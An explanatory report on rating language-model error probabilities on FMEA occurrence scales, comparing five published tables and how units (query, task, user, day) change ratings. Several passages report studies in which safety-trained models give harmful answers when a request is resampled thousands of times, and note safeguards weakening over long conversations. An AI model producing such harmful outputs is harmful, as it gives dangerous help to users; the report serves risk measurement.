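# Rating language-model error probabilities on the occurrence scales of failure mode and effects analysis

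## What is an occurrence rating, and why is it hard to give one to a language model?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product or process could fail and which failures most need fixing. The US military described a version of it in a 1949 procedure, NASA's contractors adopted it in the early 1960s, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Hospitals, food companies and software firms now use it too.

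The work happens on a worksheet. Each row holds one failure mode, meaning one specified way in which the system fails to do what it should, together with its effects, its causes and the controls already in place. Three columns hold whole numbers, usually from 1 to 10. The severity rating (S) stands for how bad the effect is, the occurrence rating (O) for how often the failure mode or its cause occurs, and the detection rating (D) for how likely the failure is to escape the controls. A 10 is the worst score in each. Here is one row, with made-up entries, for a chatbot that answers an airline's customers:

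| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Answer customers' questions about refunds |
| Failure mode | Chatbot states a refund policy that the airline does not have |
| Effect | Customer buys a ticket on the strength of it, then demands the money |
| Severity (S) | 6 |
| Cause | The policy text was missing from the material supplied to the model, and the model filled the gap |
| Occurrence (O) | 5 |
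| Prevention control | A search step adds the policy page to any question about refunds |
| Detection control | Staff read 1 conversation in 100 |
| Detection (D) | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 |

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product S × O × D, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams have traditionally used it to decide which row to work on first. Multiplying the ratings has known faults. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, a US trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the RPN with a table of action priorities in their joint handbook (AIAG, 2019). They also rewrote the occurrence table but kept the occurrence rating.

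In the example, the severity rating of 6 is fairly easy to defend because nobody gets hurt but money changes hands. The detection rating of 8 is too, because staff who read one conversation in a hundred will miss nearly every invented policy. The occurrence rating of 5 has to be based on how often the model invents a policy.

This failure is plausible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website had told a bereaved customer to apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline never explained what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case illustrates the failure mode and its effect but is not evidence about language models. A closer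 match came in April 2025, when the support bot of the coding tool Cursor reportedly made up a login policy to explain why users were being logged out. Some of them cancelled their subscriptions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*.

### A scale for things made once

Carl Carlson, in Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, defines occurrence as a ranking number for the likelihood that a failure mode and its cause will be present in the item under analysis. The team considers the product's whole design life when rating a design, and production when rating a manufacturing process. In one of Carlson's invented examples, a power steering pump delivers too little pressure because someone specified the wrong fluid. The team expects this in 1 pump in 2,000 and rates it 5. In another, a hardening machine with the wrong settings makes shafts too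 soft in 1 case in 100,000, and the rating is 3.

Faults are easy to count here because the factory makes each pump once, and each pump either develops the fault during its life or does not. At 1 in 2,000, a run of 600,000 pumps contains about 300 faulty ones. *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance* (Levinson, 2020) describes how the older automotive ratings rested on fractions like this, from half of all items at the top to one in 1.5 million at the bottom. A team could estimate its own fraction from a process capability study, which compares the variation in a production line's output with the permitted tolerances. Without one, the team might well have to guess.

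A chatbot has no such unit, because a single model answers every customer. If the model is the item, it will almost certainly invent a policy at some point during its use, so O is 10 for nearly any failure. A useful rating has to be based on uses of the model instead, which is not how the scale's designers counted.

The occurrence rating, O, usually applies to the cause of a failure, not the failure mode. According to Accendo Reliability, teams rate the cause under AIAG, VDA and the engineering standard SAE J1739, among others. In Ford's *DFMEA* (2008), a real worksheet for a steering system, the occurrence column comes directly after the column for causes. Carlson gives a practical reason for rating causes, using the example of a cable that may break because the wire corrodes or because it is too thin and cracks from fatigue. The two causes need different repairs, so it helps to know which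 is more likely.

The chatbot's false policies can also have more than one cause. Besides the missing policy text, a customer's leading question ("since you refund within 90 days, how do I apply?") might prompt one. Suppose the chatbot invents a policy in 5 answers out of 10,000, 4 because of missing text and 1 because of a leading question. A worksheet that follows the standards rates O separately for each cause, so neither rating represents the full 5 in 10,000. An engineer can see corrosion on a broken cable, but someone who finds a false policy in a transcript often can't tell why the chatbot invented it. Measurements of language models, including those described below, mostly count bad outputs regardless of cause. They therefore give the overall frequency of the failure mode, while an O rating under the standards is meant to reflect its frequency from a single cause.

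### Why a language model has an error probability

One of Carlson's readers argued that the occurrence rating for software should always be 10, because a program that follows the same path hits the same bug every time. Carlson disagreed, saying that the rating concerns the chance that the failure mode and its cause are present at all. The reader's premise usually doesn't hold for language models anyway. A model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time it is asked.

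Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, examined a harder case, in which a model nearly always answers safely. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to obtain people's banking details. They first took one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable token, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. They then used random sampling to collect 10,000 answers to each request, and 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer from the same model, though a request that does so only once in 10,000 tries would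 pass almost any ordinary test.

Always choosing the most probable token removes most of the randomness, but it does not remove the error probability, because the queries vary as well. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no intent to trick the model, could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So there are two layers of chance to keep apart. The chance that one fixed query produces a given behaviour is what Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its elicitation probability. The per-query error probability, written *p* from here on, is the average of that quantity over a stated population of queries:

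*p* = average, over queries *x* in the population, of Pr(the response to *x* shows the failure)

Suppose that 1 in 100 questions to the airline's chatbot concerns an unusual refund, and that the chatbot invents a policy for 5% of those but never does so for other questions. Then *p* = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, the same as for Carlson's pump. Someone who tested the chatbot only on unusual refunds would report 1 in 20, which is also correct, but only for questions about unusual refunds.

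This report refers repeatedly to two kinds of failure, hallucinations and harmful outputs. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for information that is not fully grounded or verifiable. A harmful output is one that a grader judges to give dangerous or abusive help, where a grader is a person or model that labels each response. Angell and colleagues used a model as the grader and set the threshold at a score of 0.75 out of 1.

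Carlson describes the occurrence rating as largely a matter of judgment. A team weighs the history of similar products, the prevention controls and the newness of the design, often before there is anything to test. Chatbot engineers have a clear advantage over the pump's engineers, because they can pay to ask a finished model the same question ten thousand times before launch. But they also face much larger volumes, since users query language models billions of times a day. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a *p* of one in a million produces an average of one harmful output a day if it receives a million queries a day. The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%. At 600,000 pumps a year, a pump fault with the same probability would occur about once in 20 months.

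### Ratings and probabilities as different kinds of number

Even with *p* in hand, one cannot simply treat it and O as two ways of writing the same thing. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by what one may do with their numbers. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four types, and each permits everything that the types above it in this table permit:

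| Scale | Example | What the numbers allow |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers given to football players | Telling same from different; counting cases |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Ranking; medians and percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Adding and subtracting differences; means and standard deviations |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying and dividing, as in "twice as long"; logarithms |

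Statisticians have argued about this scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to choose statistics, and Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal numbers often gives useful results. But the difference between an ordinal scale and a ratio scale is hard to dismiss here.

A probability is on a ratio scale. It has a true zero, and a failure with a probability of 1 in 100 is ten times as frequent as one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. An occurrence rating is only ordinal. Carlson's pump has a 5 and the soft shaft a 3, but by the frequencies in the two examples, the pump's fault is fifty times as common, although its rating is less than twice as high. A team could square its ten ratings, relabelling them 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, and every row would keep its place in the order. By Stevens's test,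 a scale that still serves its purpose after this change is not even an interval scale. The RPN nevertheless multiplies the rating as if it were on a ratio scale.

Because a probability is on a ratio scale, one may take its logarithm, and with numbers this spread out it is much the easiest way to handle them. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get it:

- log10 0.1 = −1, since 0.1 is 10 to the power −1.
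- log10 0.001 = −3.
- log10 0.0005 ≈ −3.3, which is the chatbot's 1 in 2,000.

A difference of 1 in the base-10 logarithm of a probability is a factor of ten in the probability, called a decade. Half a decade is a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten. Equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 is two decades, as is the step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

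The error probabilities of language models span many powers of ten. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays before any further training to correct it. Towards the rare end, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts at each of about 82% of the requests that Angell and colleagues tried. Even one failure in a million matters when a model receives a million queries a day. The range from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million covers five powers of ten, and a developer worried about a catastrophic failure will want to go lower still. An occurrence scale has to fit this whole range into ten whole-number ratings that engineers drew up for faults in manufactured parts.

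## What do the existing occurrence tables say about the same error rate?

Suppose the airline's team has tested its chatbot and found that it invents a refund policy in 1 answer in 2,000. The team needs a table to convert this rate into an occurrence rating. Engineers have published several such tables, and the chatbot's rating is 3, 4, 5 or 6 depending on which one the team uses.

### Five published tables

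The best-known tables come from the US car industry. Editions of its FMEA manual appeared in 1993, 1995, 2001 and 2008, according to the front matter of AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008). The fractions that Levinson describes come from the manual's older table, which this report calls the one-in-N table. iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* and Johnson's *FMECA* both reproduce it and credit AIAG. The iGrafx software applies the table automatically, so a user who enters 1 error in a sample of 20 gets an occurrence rating of 7.

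By 2002 a different table, the per-thousand table, was in use. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a reference card revised in April of that year, lists failures per thousand vehicles or items over the design life. Florida International University's *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2012) has the same ten figures for designs and repeats them for manufacturing processes, with "pieces" in place of "vehicles/items".

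Anderson (2001), in a handout for engineering students, gives two scales by textbook authors, one by Dieter from 2000 and one by McDermott from 1996. Both state the rate as one occurrence per so many "events", which are closer to queries than vehicles are.

The 2008 edition of the automotive manual changed the figures again. 16949 Store's *FMEA for Business Process Guide* (2019) reprints its table for manufacturing processes, and Carlson's two examples, the pump at 1 in 2,000 and the soft shaft at 1 in 100,000, both fit it. Here are all five, with every rate converted to the form "1 in N":

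| Rating | One-in-N | Per-thousand | Dieter | McDermott | 2008 manual (process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 or more often | 1 in 2 or more often | 1 in 3 or more often | 1 in 10 or more often |
| 9 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| 7 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 500 |
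| 5 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 16,667 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1,666,667 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,500,000 | 1 in 100,000 or less often | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000,000 or less often | Failure eliminated |

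The per-thousand table and the 2008 table agree on ratings 10 through 7 but differ below that. Carlson's pump is rated 5 under the 2008 manual, but an engineer using the 2002 card would have rated it 3.

In the 2008 table, a rating of 1 is reserved for failures that a preventive control has eliminated and no longer stands for any frequency. The lowest frequency listed, 1 in 1,000,000, is rated 2. Training a language model could hardly ever justify a 1, because it makes a bad answer less probable but not impossible. The airline would need a control outside the model, such as software that sends every refund question to a fixed page.

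### How wide the bands are

Most measured rates fall between two entries, so a team needs a rounding rule. Carlson advises taking the higher rating, and Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* gives the same instruction. Each rating then covers probabilities from its own entry down to just above the entry for the next lower rating. On the one-in-N table, for example, a rating of 5 covers probabilities from 1 in 400 down to just above 1 in 2,000.

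This range of probabilities is the rating's band. Its width in decades is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between its two ends, so the band just described is log10 (2,000 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.70 decades wide. These are the widths for all five tables, taking the top of the scale as a probability of 1:

| Rating | One-in-N | Per-thousand | Dieter | McDermott | 2008 manual (process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
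| 10 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.48 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | No lower limit |
| 1 | No lower limit | No lower limit | No lower limit | No lower limit | No frequency |

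None of the tables has even steps. The one-in-N table comes closest to a pattern, as its bands mostly widen towards the rare end. The pattern comes from the process performance index, Ppk, which Mississippi State's version lists beside each failure rate. Ppk is the distance from the average of a production run to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. It falls from 1.67 at rating 1 to 0.33 at rating 9 in steps of about one sixth, so the distance to the limit shrinks by about half a standard deviation at each step.

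The ratings seem to be spaced evenly by the quality of a production run, with the failure rates then calculated from the normal curve. At an index of 1.00, the tolerance limits lie three standard deviations from the average. A centred normal curve leaves 2,700 parts per million outside those limits, which is the figure printed for rating 5 (the "1 out of 400" beside it would be 2,500). The curve's tails thin out faster further from the average, so moving the limits out by half a standard deviation cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 2.5 near the top of the table and by a factor of 10 near the bottom.

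These steps are sensible for shafts and pistons, which can fail when a measurement drifts past a tolerance limit. A chatbot that invents a refund policy fails in a different way, so there is no reason to expect the same steps to suit it.

The per-thousand table spaces its ratings much more closely. The entries for 3 to 10 run from 0.5 to 100 per thousand, so eight of the ten ratings fall within 2.3 orders of magnitude. Everything at or below 1 in 100,000 gets a 1. The table is detailed at the rates where factories have most of their trouble. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course, puts the average defect rate at 0.23% in the car industry and 2% in aerospace, with many carmakers below 20 parts per million. On the per-thousand table, 0.23% gets a 6, 2% an 8 and 20 parts per million a 2. These are overall defect rates, and the rate from any one cause would be lower,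 but the table still has lower ratings available for most of them.

The scale gives the same rating to very different low error rates, and those differences matter for a widely used language model. Suppose a developer reduces the chance of some dangerous answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. Over a billion queries, the expected number of such answers falls from 10,000 to 10. The rating stays at 1, and it can't go lower because a note on the FAMU-FSU card rules out a rating of zero.

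McDermott's scale extends low enough for that improvement to reduce the rating from 4 to 3, but its bands are very uneven. A failure rate that falls from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 17,000 drops from a rating of 6 to 4, although it has not halved. If the rate falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,500,000, the rating stays at 4, although the failure has become 75 times rarer. Ratings 1 and 2 share the same figure, 1 in 500,000,000, so there is no band for 2.

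### One probability, five ratings

With the rounding rule settled, it is easy to look up the same *p* in each table. The row for 1 in 2,000 is the airline's chatbot:

| *p* | One-in-N | Per-thousand | Dieter | McDermott | 2008 manual (process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

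The tables' ratings differ by two or three points in every row, and no fixed correction would reconcile them. Moving from the one-in-N table to the per-thousand table raises the rating of a 1-in-10 failure by two points but lowers that of a 1-in-1,000 failure by one. Of the five tables, the per-thousand table gives common failures the highest ratings (tied with the 2008 manual) and rare ones the lowest (tied with Dieter's scale at one in a million).

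An occurrence rating means very little without the name of its table. No probability gets a 4 on both the per-thousand table and the one-in-N table, because a 4 means more frequent than 1 in 2,000 on the first and 1 in 2,000 or rarer on the second. Across the five tables, a 4 could mean anything from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 1.7 million. The chatbot's row in the worksheet at the start of this report has an occurrence rating of 5. With a *p* of 1 in 2,000, that rating is correct under Dieter's scale or the 2008 manual and wrong under the other three tables.

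Small differences in a table or in rounding can also change the rating. Mississippi State's version of the one-in-N table sets rating 1 at 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 1,500,000, which lowers the rating of a one-in-a-million failure from 2 to 1. A team that ignored the rounding rule and chose the nearest entry on a logarithmic scale would also rate this failure 1 on the standard one-in-N table, and would rate it 3 instead of 4 on McDermott's.

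Mississippi State's procedure for disagreements also says that a team split between 2 and 6 may settle on 4. On the one-in-N table, a 2 is a failure rate of 1 in 150,000, a 6 is 1 in 80, and a 4 is 1 in 2,000. Averaging the two probabilities instead of the ratings would give about 1 in 160, which is a 6. Carlson, in a reply to a reader at Accendo Reliability, advises against averaging ratings and would ask people for their reasons instead, which seems better advice when the reasons may include test data.

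### Rates per event and rates per year

The second column of McDermott's scale is in units of time. A failure that happens once a day is rated 10, once a week 8, once a month 7 and once a year 4. The lowest rating is for a failure that happens less than once every five years.

Each row pairs a rate per event with a rate per unit of time, and the two rates agree at only one volume of events. At rating 8, for example, 1 failure in 20 events equals 1 failure a week only if there are 20 events a week, or about 3 a day. The row for 7 also implies about 3 events a day, but no single process could fit the whole table, because the row for 4 implies about 46 events a day and the row for 2 implies between 270,000 and 460,000.

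The paired event and time rates in McDermott's table give different ratings for a busy chatbot. With a million queries a day and a *p* of one in a million, the chatbot gets a 4 from the event column and a 10 from the time column.

Time-based scales disagree with one another. One of the sample scales that 16949 Store offers to companies writing their own rates a failure that happens once a year as a 2, while McDermott rates it as a 4. Another sample scale counts events, so it seems well suited to queries, but it reaches its lowest rating at an even higher failure rate than the per-thousand table does. It rates 1 in 10,000 as a 2 and anything rarer as a 1.

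### The 2019 handbook

The 2019 handbook by AIAG and VDA removes frequencies from its main occurrence tables. Carlson had told a reader to expect this because teams were reading too much into figures meant only as a guideline. Levinson welcomed the change to a qualitative method as a fix for a major drawback of the old one. SAE International's FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021), also has revised occurrence criteria and includes material from the handbook.

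Under the new design table, a team rates how familiar the design is and how far its preventive controls can be trusted. Under the process table, as Omnex (2019) sets it out in a companion course, the team rates only the controls. In shortened form:

| Rating | Design: experience with the product | Process: preventive controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | New technology with no operating experience anywhere | None |
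| 8–9 | First use of an innovation, in the company or in this application, without test experience | Little effect |
| 6–7 | New design using similar technology (7), or one similar to earlier designs with tests or field use behind it (6) | Somewhat effective |
| 4–5 | Detail changes to a proven design (5), or an almost identical design with short field use (4) | Effective |
| 2–3 | Detail changes to a known design, tested or used in comparable conditions (3), or an almost identical mature design with long field use (2) | Highly effective |
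| 1 | Cause impossible by design | Failure physically impossible |

Two chatbots that each run a lightly retrained version of last year's model might well both get a 5 on the experience column, even if one invents a policy in 1 answer in 10 and the other in 1 in a million. The process table is no more exact. The airline's search step is a preventive control, but the team has to decide whether it is "somewhat effective" (6 or 7) or "effective" (4 or 5), and the table gives no figure separating the two.

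These criteria are for teams that have to rate a part before it exists. A car company knows a good deal about how similar one steering pump is to the last, but it is much harder to tell what another round of training has changed in a language model.

The June 2020 errata to the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020) include a note that the occurrence rating can drop based on validation work. The original note allowed this only for ratings of 7 to 10, but the corrected one has no such limit. Neither version specifies how large a drop a given test result would justify.

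Slides by AIAG and VDA (2019) also list an alternative table that uses incidents per thousand items or vehicles. The handbook originally had another alternative table for designs, based on failures over time, but the errata removed it. The main tables have a blank column for a company's own examples, where a team could write the range of *p* it assigns to each rating.

A company that does this should presumably use the same ranges everywhere. 16949 Store recommends one set of scales across an organisation so that people can compare the results of different analyses. Omnex's course warns against comparing ratings between teams, even for products that look identical, because the ratings are subjective. That warning makes sense when ratings rest on words such as "effective", but it makes less sense when two teams have measured *p* on the same kind of queries and looked it up in the same table.

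### Where measured rates fall

The two studies of language models described earlier, by Kalai and colleagues (2025) and Angell and colleagues (2026), supply five rates to try on the tables. The first row below concerns false birthdays and the rest concern harmful answers. The ratings are in the order one-in-N, per-thousand, Dieter, McDermott and 2008 manual:

| Model and failure | Unit | Measured rate | Ratings |
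|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, false birthday (Kalai and colleagues) | One attempt at one question | 3 in 3 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, at least one harmful answer (Angell and colleagues) | One harmful request, asked 10,000 times | 74.0% | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Olmo-3-7B, at least one harmful answer (Angell and colleagues) | One harmful request, asked 10,000 times | About 18% | 9, 10, 8, 9, 10 |
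| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answer (Angell and colleagues) | One harmful request, answered once with the most probable tokens | 1.6% | 7, 8, 7, 8, 8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, harmful answer to any one of the remaining 82% or so of requests (Angell and colleagues) | One randomly sampled answer | 0 in 10,000 | At most 4, 3, 4, 6, 5 |

The last row has upper limits because 10,000 answers without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. Three attempts at one birthday are too few to give a reliable error rate. The Llama and Olmo models are small, and their testers made only harmful requests, so none of these figures is the error rate of a leading chatbot in everyday use.

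Even so, the five rates cover much of each scale. The common failures are rated 7 to 10, where the tables differ by at most two points. At the rare end, the measurements reach their limit at about the same rate as the per-thousand table. A run of 10,000 answers without a failure can't distinguish a 3 from a 1, and a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is already rated 2.

The two Llama rows come from the same model and the same requests. On the one-in-N table, the model gets a 7 if the unit is a request answered once and a 10 if the unit is a request asked 10,000 times. Changing the unit changed the rating by as much as any change of table did.

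## What should be counted as one occurrence, and per what?

A team that writes "1 in 2,000" on a worksheet has chosen, perhaps without noticing, which event counts as a failure, what unit the 2,000 refers to, and which queries those units are drawn from. Any of these choices can change the occurrence rating by several points, but the usual worksheet has no column for recording them.

### An error is not yet a harm

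Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* explains that wrong information harms no one directly but is one link in a chain of causes. When the airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, a customer loses money only after reading the policy, believing it and buying a ticket because of it, and many customers won't. In the sample row, the severity rating of 6 is for a customer who has bought the ticket, whereas a measured rate of 1 in 2,000 includes every invented policy.

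Makers of medical devices can divide this chain in two. In the terms of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices, a hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The probability of harm is their product:

P = P1 × P2

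Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009), which reproduces the 2007 edition of the standard, warns against confusing the probability of a fault with the probability of harm. A fault may never create a hazardous situation, and a hazardous situation may not lead to harm.

The companion guidance, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), gives the example of a live wire under a device's cover. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off the wire (0.1), and the user connects the device and turns it on (0.1), then takes off the cover (0.1). If these events are independent, P1 is their product, 1 in 100,000. The user may then touch the wire, and P2 is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. For this one hazardous situation, P1 times P2 is therefore 1 in a million for discomfort, 1 in 10 million for a burn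 and 1 in 100 million for death.

Suppose that 1 customer in 10 who reads an invented policy buys a ticket because of it. The harm then happens once in 20,000 answers, which gets a 4 in the 2008 manual's table, while the error itself gets a 5. The sample FMEA row in effect sets P2 to 1, because it pairs the frequency of the error with the severity of the harm. The guidance allows this when a manufacturer can't estimate P2. This is cautious and works well when P1 is so low that the risk is negligible anyway, or so high that the risk clearly needs reducing. For values of P1 in between, it can rank a row too high.

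The split between P1 and P2 is optional. Bills (2023) wrote in a forum post, *Probability of Occurrence*, that the two began as a teaching tool and that nobody meant them as a requirement. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* advises judging most software risks on severity alone, because software does not wear out and the probability of a dangerous bug is very hard to estimate. That argument is weaker for language models, since a team can estimate P1 by sampling answers. P2 is harder to estimate because it depends on what people do after reading the answer. ISO's (2026) guidance on applying the standard to machine learning expressly excludes large language models and generative AI.

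### Hallucinations that matter and hallucinations that don't

Even without P2, a team can define its failure more narrowly than "any hallucination". Allaf and Ozcan tested how much difference this makes in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026). They asked five models without search tools the same 100 questions about orthodontics and collected one answer per question from each model. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that does not exist, such as a fictitious bracket system.

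Allaf and Ozcan sorted the errors by what a clinician who believed them might do. A citation that nobody can trace makes an answer harder to check. An invented appliance wastes time and money. An invented treatment protocol, an outdated clinical claim or a wrong number could change what happens to the patient. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination of some kind, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could alter treatment:

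| Model | Any hallucination | Could alter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, though in fact only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places. The gaps change much more. The best and worst models are 27 percentage points apart in the first column and 6 in the second, where no two models differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. (With 100 questions, the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, so there may well be one.)

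The first column mostly reflects how the models cite. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, and the researchers could not find 48.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, of which they could not find 15.8%. Another 78 answers counted as hallucinations only because the citation-checking software failed to finish. If those answers are not counted as hallucinations, the overall rate falls from 89.8% to 74.2%.

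So prevalence in this test roughly indicated which models were worse, but it was a poor guide to how much worse they were. The sevenfold gap between the overall rates is uncertain because the authors themselves decided which errors were harmless and which were consequential, and no outside clinician rated the answers. Under six alternative definitions, the gap ranged from 2.1-fold to 7.9-fold. The 13.0% figure is also not a rate of harm, since nobody treated a patient on the basis of these answers. It is closer to a P1 with a more careful definition of the hazardous situation.

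Both overall rates are too high for many occurrence scales to distinguish. The half-decade scale, which rounds 12 + 2 log10 *p* up to a whole number and keeps the result between 1 and 10, rates both 10. For rarer failures, a factor of seven would change the rating by one or two points. A dental software company would still do better to give invented citations and invented protocols separate rows, because their effects differ and so need different severity ratings.

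### From one query to a user, a task or a day

Once the team has defined the event, it can convert the error probability from one unit to another. Suppose that each query fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. A query passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* queries all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

Pr(at least one failure in *n* queries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Expected number of failures = *np*

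The expected number of failures, *np*, and the chance of at least one failure are almost equal while *np* is small, but they diverge as *np* grows because the chance can't exceed 1. The chance is about 18% at *np* = 0.2, 63% at *np* = 1, and 86% at *np* = 2.

The table below applies this to a *p* of one in a million. The user asks ten questions a day. The agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to work through a task, in this case 200 times. The whole service receives a million queries a day. The last column uses McDermott's rates per event.

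| Unit | Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Half-decade rating | McDermott rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 4 |
| One agent task | 200 | 0.0002 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| One user's year | 3,650 | 0.00365 | 1 in 274 | 8 | 7 |
| One day of the whole service | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 10 | 10 |

The model is equally reliable in every row. On the half-decade scale, each tenfold increase in *n* adds two points until the rating reaches the top.

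Errors can be counted per day or per alarm as well as per query. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines a language model that checks each day's news for an event that happens on about 1 day in 1,000. The model gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. It correctly reports the event on 0.099% of days and reports an event that did not happen on 0.999% of days, so ten of every eleven alarms are false. The error rate is 1% per day checked, which rates 8 on the half-decade scale, and 91% per alarm, which rates 10. The per-alarm rating is the relevant one for someone whose job is to follow up the alarms.

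### When failures come in clusters

The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, but the formula for the expected number does not. If a model receives a million queries a day with an average *p* of one in a million, it will average one failure a day whether or not the failures are correlated. If failures tend to cluster, more days will have none and some will have many.

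The airline could easily have such a day. If someone accidentally deletes the refund policy from the material supplied to the model, the chatbot may invent an answer to every refund question until the policy is restored. ISO 14971 calls this kind of defect a systematic fault, which produces a failure whenever certain inputs or conditions arise and otherwise stays hidden. Averaged over a year, the failures might give a *p* of 1 in 2,000, which would be too high for the ordinary days and too low for the day the policy was missing.

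Occurrences also cluster by user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are conditions of users rather than failures of the model, but if they were rated on the half-decade scale, moving from messages to weekly users would add two points in both cases. If the signs fell on messages at random, the ratios of the user percentages to the message percentages, 7 and 5, would each roughly equal the number of messages an average user sends in a week. They will be lower than that number if the same people show the signs repeatedly, as one would expect.

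A long conversation can also change *p*. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. A test that sends one message at a time would miss this. OpenAI has also described risks that become clear only over several messages. There may then be no single bad response to count, and the conversation is the smallest sensible unit.

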